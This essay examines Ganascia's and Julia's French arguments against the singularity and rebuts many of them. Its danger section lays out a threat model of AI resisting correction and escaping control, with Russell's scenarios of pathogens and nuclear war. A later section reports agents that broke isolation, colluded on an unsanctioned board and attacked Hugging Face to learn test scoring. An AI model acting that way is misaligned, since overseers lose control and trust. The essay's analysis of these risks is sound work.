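# French skepticism of the singularity: Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Luc Julia and others

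## What the singularity is, and the two French books against it

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and human history changes course. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and futurists later put dates on it. It is now part of a debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Two French computer scientists wrote well-known books against the idea. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia published *Le mythe de la singularité* ("The Myth of the Singularity") in 2017, and Luc Julia published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist") in 2019. Both conclude that machines will not take over, but their arguments differ, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

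### Singularity, AGI and superintelligence

People often use these three terms interchangeably. Ganascia objected to that in a 2024 interview, Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?*, and drew useful distinctions between them.

The singularity, as he describes it, is a claim about history. Machines become as powerful as people, and then one of several things happens: they supplant humanity, or humanity submits to them, or people merge with them by copying their consciousness onto computers and from there into robots. (Ganascia has written a novel about the merger, under the pen name Gabriel Naëj, in which a young man's mother arranges to come back after her death in a robot's body.)

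Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do the whole range of human intellectual tasks. Programs already imitate some human cognitive functions, and believers in AGI expect that programs will one day imitate all of them. This would not require uploading a mind. Superintelligence means a machine that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The intelligence explosion is the rapid, repeated improvement that would follow if a machine could design better machines.

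Ganascia grants that the ideas are connected, since AGI would open a way to superintelligence, and believers in the singularity assumed a general intelligence that machines could copy. Still, a person can accept one idea and reject another. Engineers might build an AGI and then find every further gain slow and expensive, so that no intelligence explosion follows. And finding mind uploading absurd is no reason to doubt AGI. The singularity that Ganascia set out to refute in 2017 combined several ideas, including digital immortality, and a good argument against the combination may not apply to each of them.

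The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, complain that the borrowed word makes something out of science fiction look scientific. Their complaint is fair at least for the exponential curves that futurists like to draw, because a quantity that grows exponentially (dx/dt = kx) is finite at every date, so its curve has no singularity. To produce one, the percentage growth rate has to rise as the quantity rises. If dx/dt = kx², for example, then x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which goes to infinity at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀). The boldest version of the intelligence explosion assumes that machine intelligence will feed back on itself in something like this second way, at least for a while, though nobody expects it to become literally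 infinite.

### From Good to Bostrom

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to use the word, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased. Von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", but he apparently meant ordinary progress, not a superhuman machine.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the conclusion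 also requires that design problems not get harder faster than the designers get better, and Good offered no proof of that in that passage. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also thought that human survival depended on building it early, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

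Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made "the singularity" the name of the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993, he called it a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In the abstract he expected the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, so by 2023, with the end of the human era shortly after. In the body of the essay he was more specific, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Later writers often get these dates wrong. Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that Vinge had predicted 2023 and that the singularity was clearly not here. Leroux and Larivée say Vinge chose 2023 and corrected himself a little later. But 2023 and 2030 both appear in the same essay, and at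 the end of 2026 the later date is still four years off, so the missed 2023 date is a weaker argument against Vinge than it seems.

Vinge based the forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he described four possible routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He suspected that the human-computer route, which he called intelligence amplification, would be easier than pure AI. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Julia, who prefers to read "AI" as augmented intelligence, starts from much the same pairing of person and tool, but he takes it as a reason for calm.

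Vinge also described what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever become aware. He wrote that John Searle's and Roger Penrose's arguments against machine minds, if valid, might mean that the singularity never comes.

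Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, brought the idea to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he set the date at 2045. He extrapolated from exponential trends, the best known being Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He welcomed the prospect of people merging with their machines and multiplying their own intelligence. Moore's law is less reliable than it looks on a chart, because transistors cannot shrink forever. Leroux and Larivée recall that in 2022 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said Moore's law was finished, and the head of its rival Intel said a few days later that it was alive; both had products to sell that fitted their opinions.

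In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom shifted the discussion from the date of the singularity toward control, asking what a machine much more capable than people would do and whether its makers could still correct it. He argued that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. He also argued that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate goals.

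### The case for danger

The argument that AI safety researchers make today owes more to Bostrom than to Kurzweil. It runs as follows.

1. People build a system that is better than they are at planning and acting across many fields.
2. They give it a goal, through instructions or through training, and they specify the goal badly. What they wrote down or rewarded differs from what they wanted. The stock example, which Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) put before French readers, is an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.
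3. Money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so the system gathers them.
4. If people switch the system off or rewrite it, it will not reach the goal, so it resists correction. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, calls self-preservation an intermediate goal on the way to just about any other, according to a summary of an interview with him on the site Stellar Moments.
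5. Since the system is more capable than the people trying to stop it, they lose control for good, or they die because they were in the way.

None of the steps requires the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. It has a goal only in the sense that a chess program has the goal of winning. A program that trains only on winning and losing will learn to protect its queen, because losing the queen usually means losing the game. Proponents of the argument think a system acting in the world would protect its money and continued operation for the same reason, because losing them would usually prevent it from reaching its goal.

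The argument also works without an intelligence explosion. An explosion would leave people less time to notice the problem, but the later steps also apply to a system that engineers improved slowly over decades. Showing that Kurzweil's curves are nonsense is therefore not enough to refute the argument.

One objection is that the third and fourth steps seem most convincing for a system that pursues one open-ended goal over a long time, and much less so for one that does a bounded task and stops. Engineers might also find the bad specification in testing, while the system is still weak enough to fix, or they might confine the system. Vinge considered confinement in 1993 and rejected it with a thought experiment about a person under house arrest whose jailers think a million times more slowly. One of the jailers' days would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to come up with helpful advice that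 would incidentally set the prisoner free. Vinge also considered built-in rules, but expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favor the dangerous ones. Readers who doubt that any machine will think that much faster than people can also doubt the conclusion of the thought experiment, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on such a speed advantage.

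Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Agence France-Presse a current version of the case in September 2026. He said in Noovo Info's *Technologies apocalyptiques* (2026) that if a future AI escaped control and judged that people were obstructing its goals, it could use robots to make and release new pathogens, or persuade people to start a nuclear war, for instance by hacking early-warning systems. It might also act in ways people would not understand, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. Russell said these fears do not concern present systems. For the next year or two, he considered misuse by humans, such as a terrorist attack, the larger risk.

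### The French press in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic in early September 2026 prompted the interview with Russell. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused the industry of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. In Noovo Info's *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»* (2026), Coxon added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. People were already receptive to the warning because OpenAI's systems had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer.

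Within days Atlantico's *10% de chances d’être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026) announced that human extinction was back in the debate. On October 1 the trade-union magazine NVO replied, in *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), that researchers had tirelessly refuted the idea and that technology giants were using it to influence regulation. Libération then published Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), in which Jordan, an American pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, called superintelligence a science-fiction term. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, said he had no fear of extinction at all, as Developpez.com reported in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. NVO's claim that the idea has been refuted goes too far, because experts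 still disagree. Hundreds of AI experts and executives signed a statement in 2023 asking governments to take extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear weapons, and researchers as prominent as Russell still argue that the risk is real. By then, the two best-known French skeptical books were already seven and nine years old.

### The two books

Ganascia, born in 1955, is a Paris computer science professor who has specialized in AI for decades. In 2016 he became chair of the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organization. Éditions du Seuil published his *Le mythe de la singularité*, subtitled "Should we fear artificial intelligence?", in its popular-science series Science ouverte. The 135-page book is written for general readers. In its summary, the publisher calls Kurzweil and Bostrom "technogurus" and describes their movement as a new millenarianism, a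 belief that the end of the present world is approaching. Ganascia argues that the singularity is a myth presented as science, with no sound science behind it.

Julia, a French engineer born in 1966, is known for early work on the kind of voice assistant that became Apple's Siri, and he was a Samsung executive when his book came out. He wrote the 287-page *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* with the novelist Ondine Khayat, and First Editions published it in Paris. Its blurb is aimed at people who understand nothing about AI or who fear that wicked robots will seize power. The book's thesis is that the things people call artificial intelligence are tools with no intelligence of their own.

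Both books came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so neither author had a machine at hand that could converse on almost any subject. Ganascia criticizes the singularity as a story about the future, along with the people who tell it, while Julia objects to the name "artificial intelligence". He writes that everything started with "an immense misunderstanding" at the 1956 Dartmouth College conference, which launched AI as a field of research.

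## Ganascia: the singularity is a myth and machines have no will

Ganascia concedes more to his opponents than the title of his book suggests. In the lead article of The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he explained the Dartmouth conjecture, the hypothesis behind the 1956 conference. It holds that every cognitive function, among which Ganascia includes scientific discovery and artistic creativity, can be described precisely enough to program a computer to reproduce it. He wrote that in more than sixty years nothing had disproved the conjecture or proved it beyond doubt.

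He also wrote that machines already exceeded human cognitive faculties in most fields. Programs had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 and the best Go players in 2016, and they diagnosed melanomas from phone photographs better than dermatologists did. In 1958 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that a machine would become world chess champion within ten years. Ganascia counts this among the "reckless pronouncements" of the early days, and it did look reckless in 1965, when a ten-year-old beat a computer at chess. But a machine did beat the world champion, 29 years after Simon's deadline, so a missed date is weak evidence that the predicted event will never happen.

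These concessions mean Ganascia can't rely on a limit to what machines can do. If the Dartmouth conjecture is true, engineers could in principle build a machine with every human cognitive function, which is roughly what AGI means. Most of his case is therefore about how futurists make their forecasts, whether a machine could want anything, and why technology companies talk as they do.

### Exponential curves and automated research

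Futurists who put a date on the singularity usually started from Moore's law. In an article that builds on Ganascia's book, Leroux and Larivée object that Moore's law is only a trend that engineers observed.

Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over decades. A quantity that doubles every two years for 60 years doubles 30 times, and 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Leroux and Larivée report that Moore first observed a doubling every 18 months. At that pace, the quantity doubles 40 times in 60 years, and 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion, a thousand times more. Forecasts are affected in the same way. Between 2005, when Kurzweil published his book, and 2045, his date for the singularity, a two-year doubling time gives a millionfold increase, while a three-year doubling time gives only about a ten thousandfold increase. Past data don't determine the pace for the next forty years. All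 these figures also describe growth in the number of transistors, which should not be confused with growth in intelligence.

Kurzweil extended his curve beyond computing to the history of life. The neurobiologist Yehezkel Ben-Ari reviewed Ganascia's book approvingly in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution*, on Le blog de Benari. He objected that mass extinctions 445, 370, 250, 200 and 66 million years ago do not fit an exponential. I think this objection fails because Kurzweil plotted the arrival of new things (mammals, cities, computers), which can speed up despite interruptions.

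 ​A better complaint is that Kurzweil chose which arrivals to count, and recent ones are easier to remember.

Leroux and Larivée also see a contradiction in believing that Moore's law will continue smoothly and that history will then suddenly break. But smooth growth can produce a sudden break. Suppose each improvement to an AI system makes possible a further improvement r times as large. An initial improvement of size 1 then leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. The total is 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9, and at r = 1 it grows without limit. A gradual rise in r can therefore turn modest progress into an explosion. Whether r ever reaches 1 is an empirical question.

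In 2017 there was little to measure, but the leading laboratories now publish figures on AI that does AI research. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Journal du Net told French readers in *En IA, une année compte désormais double, bientôt triple* (2026) that a company or country whose security plans ignore this automation will underestimate how fast capabilities change.

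The old objection is much weaker against these forecasts, because they rest on a mechanism, roughly the one Good described in 1965. It still holds in part, because six months of data is a short trend and the share of work AI does is not the rate of progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast. This calculation leaves out any help AI gives people with their own share, and the wait for computing power, which automation does not remove. So the figures show a feedback loop that has started to matter, but not yet an explosion.

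Ganascia's answer on self-improvement is less convincing. When the interviewer from Visionary Marketing suggested in 2024 that a machine could reprogram itself, he replied that this was the definition of machine learning and nothing new. But in ordinary machine learning, a program adjusts numbers within a procedure that engineers designed. A research agent can change the procedure itself, and a better procedure helps produce the next agent.

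Leroux and Larivée also attribute to his book the claim that a machine generates no knowledge and only processes what people already know, as when a program detects cancer on an X-ray. That would severely limit automated research. The claim fits poorly with his 2018 statement that scientific discovery falls under a conjecture that is still open, and later events contradict it. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

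### Myth, religion and testability

Ganascia also uses the word "myth" in his title to argue that the singularity is a religious story presented as science. The review on Le blog de Benari reports that he compares it to the monotheistic religions' belief in a better world to come. Other French critics compare it instead to Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements that promised escape from the material world through special knowledge. La Vie des idées (2018) traces the Gnostic reading of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, to the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier.

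In *Is transhumanism a form of gnosis?*, Deprez examined the comparison with Gnosticism by applying the philosopher Hans Jonas's definition of gnosis to two transhumanist ideas, the rejection of the body and the singularity. He concluded that it is right to see the movement in religious terms but hard to see it as gnosis. He suggested a different ancestor, Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who taught that history moves through successive ages toward a final spiritual one. Joachim seems a better fit because the singularity is also a theory about where history is going.

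Even if the resemblance is as close as these writers think, it doesn't justify the conclusion in Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* that warnings about AI should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as an expression of old anxieties. Where people got an idea affects how far to trust them if they offer no other support for it, and a long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to ask for evidence. But once they offer a mechanism, it has to be judged on its own. Leroux and Larivée unintentionally supply a counterexample when they complain that promoters of the singularity rarely mention nuclear war or global warming. Both resemble an apocalypse, and Leroux and Larivée rightly take them seriously anyway.

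In *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique*, the French philosopher Kammerer (2013) accepted that the singularity resembles a religious idea but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that even an atheist who believes that nothing exists outside the material universe should take seriously the possibility that a godlike being will one day come into existence. His argument is useful against anyone who thinks that calling the singularity theological is enough to refute it.

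A more specific charge is that the singularity is unscientific. Leroux and Larivée apply Karl Popper's test, which requires that some possible observation could refute a scientific theory. They complain that believers predict mind transfer, conscious robots and biological enhancement, on various dates, so some version will always survive. This criticism is fair to the movement as a whole but less fair to individual forecasts. Vinge, for example, said he would be surprised if the event came after 2030, and anyone can check whether it has happened by then. Ganascia himself treated the idea as testable when he remarked that 2023 had passed without a singularity. A claim can also fail Popper's test and still be true, so this argument can at most put the burden of proof on the forecasters.

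### Does danger require a will?

Ganascia's most important argument would hold even if every forecast about machines' capabilities came true. He distinguishes technical autonomy from moral autonomy. A machine has technical autonomy when a chain of physical causes leads from the information it takes in to a decision, with no human step in between. Moral autonomy means having a will and setting one's own ends. In The UNESCO Courier, he wrote that machines have only technical autonomy. They may mislead people making decisions, but they remain subject to the objectives people assign them, and he concluded that they pose "no existential threat to humanity".

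In the 2024 interview, Ganascia traced the idea that machines have no will to Blaise Pascal, who built a calculating machine in the seventeenth century. Pascal wrote that its effects came closer to thought than anything animals do, but that it did nothing to justify attributing a will to it, as people do to animals. Ganascia thinks this is still true of computers. He repeatedly says that their performance can be extraordinary, but he holds that no level of performance gives them a will.

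The mathematician Cédric Villani made a similar argument about ChatGPT in a publication of Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. He called ChatGPT a mathematical function because it takes a question and returns an answer, whereas a person exists even when nobody asks anything. That describes a chatbot well. An agent uses the same kind of function in a loop, in which the function outputs a command, a computer runs it, and the result becomes part of the next input. The loop can run for days and change a good deal in the world, but the computer is still only evaluating a function many times.

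Even if machines have no will, it doesn't follow that they are safe. The case for danger starts from an objective that people assigned and specified badly, and it doesn't require the machine to have a will. To conclude that machines pose no threat because they pursue only assigned objectives, Ganascia must also assume that people will assign the right objectives or will always be able to correct the wrong ones.

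One of Ganascia's own examples shows the gap. He imagines a self-driving car with emotions that refuses to take its passenger to the beach because of the sand, and drives to a cinema with a clean car park instead. Ganascia says such a machine would be a disaster and that fortunately it doesn't exist. But the car doesn't need emotions to behave this way. If its makers had rewarded it in training for staying clean and given too little weight to the passenger's request, it could do the same. Ganascia's own research also suggests that a machine without a will can do harm, since there would otherwise be little need for it. His team works on computational ethics, in which a machine examines the likely consequences of its actions and chooses the one that best fits the rules people gave it.

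Ganascia can reasonably reply that if the trouble comes from a badly chosen objective, then people caused it and can fix it with better engineering and firmer control. A machine that wants nothing has no reason of its own to resist when somebody changes its objective. On this view, "loss of control" is a dramatic name for a malfunction. Those who think AI is dangerous answer that a system can resist correction simply because correction would make it less likely to reach its objective. The disagreement is therefore about how capable systems behave when human controls stand between them and a goal, which people can observe.

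The best-known observation so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their cybersecurity skills. An August investigation by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

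Ganascia could claim this as support. The agents did not invent an end of their own. People had put them in a test, built the isolation that failed, and trained them on scores, which is why the scoring mattered. The test was also about hacking, so it is less surprising that the agents hacked something. His opponents can accept all of this and still point out that nobody asked or wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents worked around a restriction and coordinated with each other in pursuit of an intermediate goal, getting information that would help with a score. The incident is a long way from extinction, and it doesn't show that people could not regain control of a more capable system. But it does show that machines with no will in Ganascia's sense can cause serious harm, so it weakens his inference more than his premise.

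A deeper problem is that Ganascia's argument depends on what he means by "will", and Andler and Khamassi (2026) note how hard it is to characterize autonomy. If having a will means behaving in certain ways, such as holding on to a goal when people try to change it, then whether machines have one matters a great deal for safety, but future tests could prove him wrong. If it means something inner, like consciousness or moral responsibility, then no behavior could refute him, and nobody could use his claim to predict how a machine will behave. He mostly seems to mean the inner kind. In the interview he said there was nothing wrong with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practice of describing a machine as if it had beliefs and aims, which is all that the case for danger requires.

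### Can plural intelligence be general?

In 2024 Ganascia added an argument against AGI itself. He cited the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences and brain imaging, which shows that the areas active during a task vary from person to person. He reasoned that intelligence cannot be general because it differs for each individual.

The inference works against one idea, that there is a single scale on which a machine passes "the human level" on a particular day. If there are many kinds of intelligence, no such scale exists, and charts that draw one are misleading. Recent results seem to fit this view, since OpenAI's research agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

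It doesn't work against AGI, though, because a machine could cover the whole range of human tasks with a hundred separate abilities. A hospital treats a wide range of diseases, though no one doctor there can treat them all. The psychology is also less settled than he implies. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists find it useful to calculate an IQ. Leroux and Larivée, who agree with Ganascia about the singularity, rely on IQ scores in the same article to argue that human reasoning has declined.

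Ganascia seems to see that plurality alone doesn't support his conclusion. He allowed in the interview that machines might come to emulate every cognitive capacity better than people do, but said they still would not be more intelligent, because they have no consciousness. Here he drops the argument from plurality and returns to a claim about inner life, which faces the same difficulty as before.

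### The firefighter who lights fires

Ganascia compares the people who build these machines and keep warning about them to a *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who commits arson. According to Leroux and Larivée, his book suggests that technology companies do this for publicity, for political gain, and out of a weakness for grandiose projects. The researchers Alexandre and Comte (2021) write in *L'IA, entre fascination et rejet* that, for Ganascia, staging a debate about a super-AI that might rule the world also draws attention away from the companies' economic interests and the applications they already run. Alexandre and Comte add the example of self-driving cars, where the public argued about whether a car should sacrifice its passengers or a child in the road, but hardly discussed whether it wanted such cars.

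Leroux and Larivée point out that a company has little to lose by warning of a catastrophe, because if it never comes, nobody is angry and most people are relieved. They compare this to the alarm over the year 2000 computer bug. That example is ambiguous because programmers spent years repairing systems before the date, and a warning that people act on often looks exaggerated afterward.

In 2024, Ganascia directed the charge at Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by name. He interprets Altman's statement that machines will take over as a claim to authority, implying that the experts understand this and the public doesn't, so the public should leave it to them. He was equally suspicious of Elon Musk's proposal to protect people from AI with brain implants, because Musk would then decide what went into their heads. Altman has continued to warn about AI. On December 7, 2026, Le Monde Informatique's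 *Sam Altman appelle les laboratoires d'IA à encadrer la course* reported that he was calling for common limits among the leading laboratories and was worried about systems that contribute to their own improvement. Yet in September 2026, OpenAI had said in a post titled *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Altman's behavior is an excellent illustration of the firefighter-arsonist, but we can't infer insincerity from it, because a sincere person in a race would be expected to act the same way. A laboratory that stops alone may lose to the others, so its head might keep building while asking for limits that bind everyone.

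Even if companies warn of the danger purely out of self-interest, their motive is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. After a warning, the odds that the danger is real are the prior odds multiplied by P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger). If companies would issue the same warning in either case, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The warning is then neither evidence of danger nor evidence of safety. Other evidence is more useful, including the arguments of people with less to gain, such as Stuart Russell, and the record of what the systems have done.

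The comparison also implies that the danger is real, which Ganascia elsewhere denies. A firefighter who commits arson lights real fires. If there were no fire, the companies would be guilty of a hoax, and the right response would be to ignore them. Ganascia can answer that the fire stands for a different danger, the concentration of power in a few companies and their owners, which he told Visionary Marketing people should watch. But an owner can want power and also have a system that pursues its objective badly. A company that races for power has less time to check what it has built, so someone who accepts Ganascia's account of the companies has more reason to worry about their machines.

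## Julia: computing is not intelligence

Ganascia leaves open whether engineers could program every human cognitive function. Julia thinks the founders of AI framed the question badly, because computers calculate, and more calculation does not produce intelligence. His argument is mostly about existing machines, which makes it easier to check.

Julia and Khayat (2019) argue that computing is not intelligence in "The misnomer", a chapter of *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, the English translation of their book. The Dartmouth organizers proposed that ten men spend two months working out how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They made progress toward expert systems, programs that follow rules taken from specialists, but did not find out how to simulate intelligence. The name "artificial intelligence" stuck anyway. Julia calls it a sham because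 it describes "what one wishes computers could do". He reviews famous machines, from Pascal's calculator to Tesla's Autopilot, and finds that each is a specialized tool. He would keep the initials "AI" but use them for "augmented intelligence", in which the person is intelligent and the tool makes the person more capable.

The chapter concludes that the word is wrong, that the machines "don't invent anything new", and that no AI is beyond human control or will lead to human extinction. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a machine could be unintelligent by any definition and still produce something new or do great harm.

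### Cats, chess and Go

Julia writes that a machine needs about 100,000 pictures of cats to recognize a cat with 95% accuracy, while a child needs two. He infers that brains work very differently from the programs people write.

Julia's figure for the number of pictures a machine needs is too high. In a 2013 Kaggle contest, entrants were given 25,000 labeled pictures, half of cats and half of dogs, and the winning program told them apart about 99% of the time. The winner had started from a network already trained on more than a million other pictures, some of them of cats and dogs. The child has a head start too. A two-year-old who has been awake twelve hours a day has spent about 30 million seconds looking at the world (730 × 12 × 3,600) before seeing the two cats.

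Julia is right that machines still learn less efficiently than people. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who thinks that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But we can infer little from this about what a machine can do once it has learned. Engineers can also copy a trained network onto as many computers as they like, while each child has to learn for itself.

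Julia explains Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as "brute force". He writes that it had thousands of complete games in memory and could look further ahead than Kasparov. He is right about the looking ahead, but the stored games mattered much less and helped mainly in the opening. Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it examined more than 100 million positions a second and scored them using roughly 8,000 patterns.

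Even at that speed, Deep Blue could not try every possibility. Julia's lowest estimate for the number of possibilities in chess is 10⁴³, and going through them at 10⁸ a second would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years. Deep Blue therefore had to break off each line of play and estimate which side had the better position, using chess knowledge its designers had built in. Julia's description is broadly fair, because the machine applied its speed to knowledge that people had supplied, and it could do nothing except play chess.

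Go is a harder case for Julia's argument. He accepts that brute force cannot work there, since his estimates of the number of possibilities run from 10¹⁷² to 10⁷⁶². He explains that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from 30 million moves taken from 160,000 games and then improved by playing against itself. His training figures match those DeepMind published, and they fit his view that machines parrot what people have taught them.

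But in October 2017, more than a year before the French book came out, DeepMind described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. The programmers gave it the rules but no human games. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search used both to look ahead and choose better moves. The network then trained to match the search's choices and the final result, which made the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

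Julia's account of Go leaves out AlphaGo Zero. The omission matters because the program was trained without human games, so it cannot have been copying them. But AlphaGo Zero does support his point about cats. A professional who played five games a day for thirty years would play about 55,000 games, roughly a ninetieth of the number the program needed.

### The word

The Dartmouth proposal claimed only that a machine could be made to "simulate" intelligence, which is more modest than the promise Julia attacks. Some definitions of AI also avoid his objection. In Regards' *L'IA rend fou*, Villani recalled that his 2018 report to the French president defined AI as any electronic technique that automates a task people would have thought reserved for humans. By that definition AI exists, whatever happens inside the machine. But the definition covers less and less as people get used to what machines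 do.

At the other extreme, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that language models qualify as AGI if people judge them by the standard they use for one another, which has never required perfection. Salvaggio (2026) replied in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that this argument relies on functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does rather than what it is made of. The two sides could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the models count as AGI.

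Julia himself uses the word "intelligence" loosely. In "The misnomer" he writes that today's services "can be considered intelligent". In a December 2025 talk at a Paris school, according to the notes in Franklin Paris' *Mythes et réalités des Intelligences Artificielles génératives* (2025), he called Pascal's calculator the first AI and Deep Blue an intelligent machine in a specific domain. His real complaint seems to be that people hear "intelligence" and picture a mind, or what he calls "Hollywood" AI, as ActuIA reported when the book came out. This is a fair and useful warning for anyone reading a press release, but it doesn't show what machines can or can't do.

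### Do machines invent nothing new?

In *The AI Illusion*, the English version of his follow-up book on generative AI, Julia (2026) extends the second claim to chatbots and image generators. He argues that they recombine existing data in response to a prompt and do not create. Yet he had already written in 2019 that AlphaGo won with methods and strategies "that were not at all human". If no person had those strategies, the program seems to have invented them.

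Mathematics is a better test of the claim than art or prose, because mathematicians can check whether a result is new and correct. Three results from 2026 are relevant.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c, which grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this without a known better arrangement to copy, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

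The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps whose coordinates are polynomials. If a certain determinant built from the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map then undoes it everywhere. By July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample in three dimensions, which also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

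A rough count shows why. A polynomial in three variables of degree 7 or less (a limit chosen only for illustration) has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three of them has 360. If every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, there are 3³⁶⁰ possible maps, or about 10¹⁷². That is close to Julia's lowest estimate for Go, where he agrees that brute force is hopeless.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, and it governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Computers had already checked more than ten trillion zeros and found every one on the line. That was brute force in the ordinary sense, and it could never have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros.

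Julia can reply that people chose these problems. Erdős, Riemann and others asked the questions, and later mathematicians decided which were worth caring about. He said in the December 2025 talk that AI "generates" while people create through the prompt. This reply has some force, because choosing a good question is a large part of mathematics. But a prompt that asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains only the question, which mathematicians had been asking for more than 160 years. Calling the person who types it the creator of the proof is like saying that a teacher who sets an exercise creates the pupil's answer.

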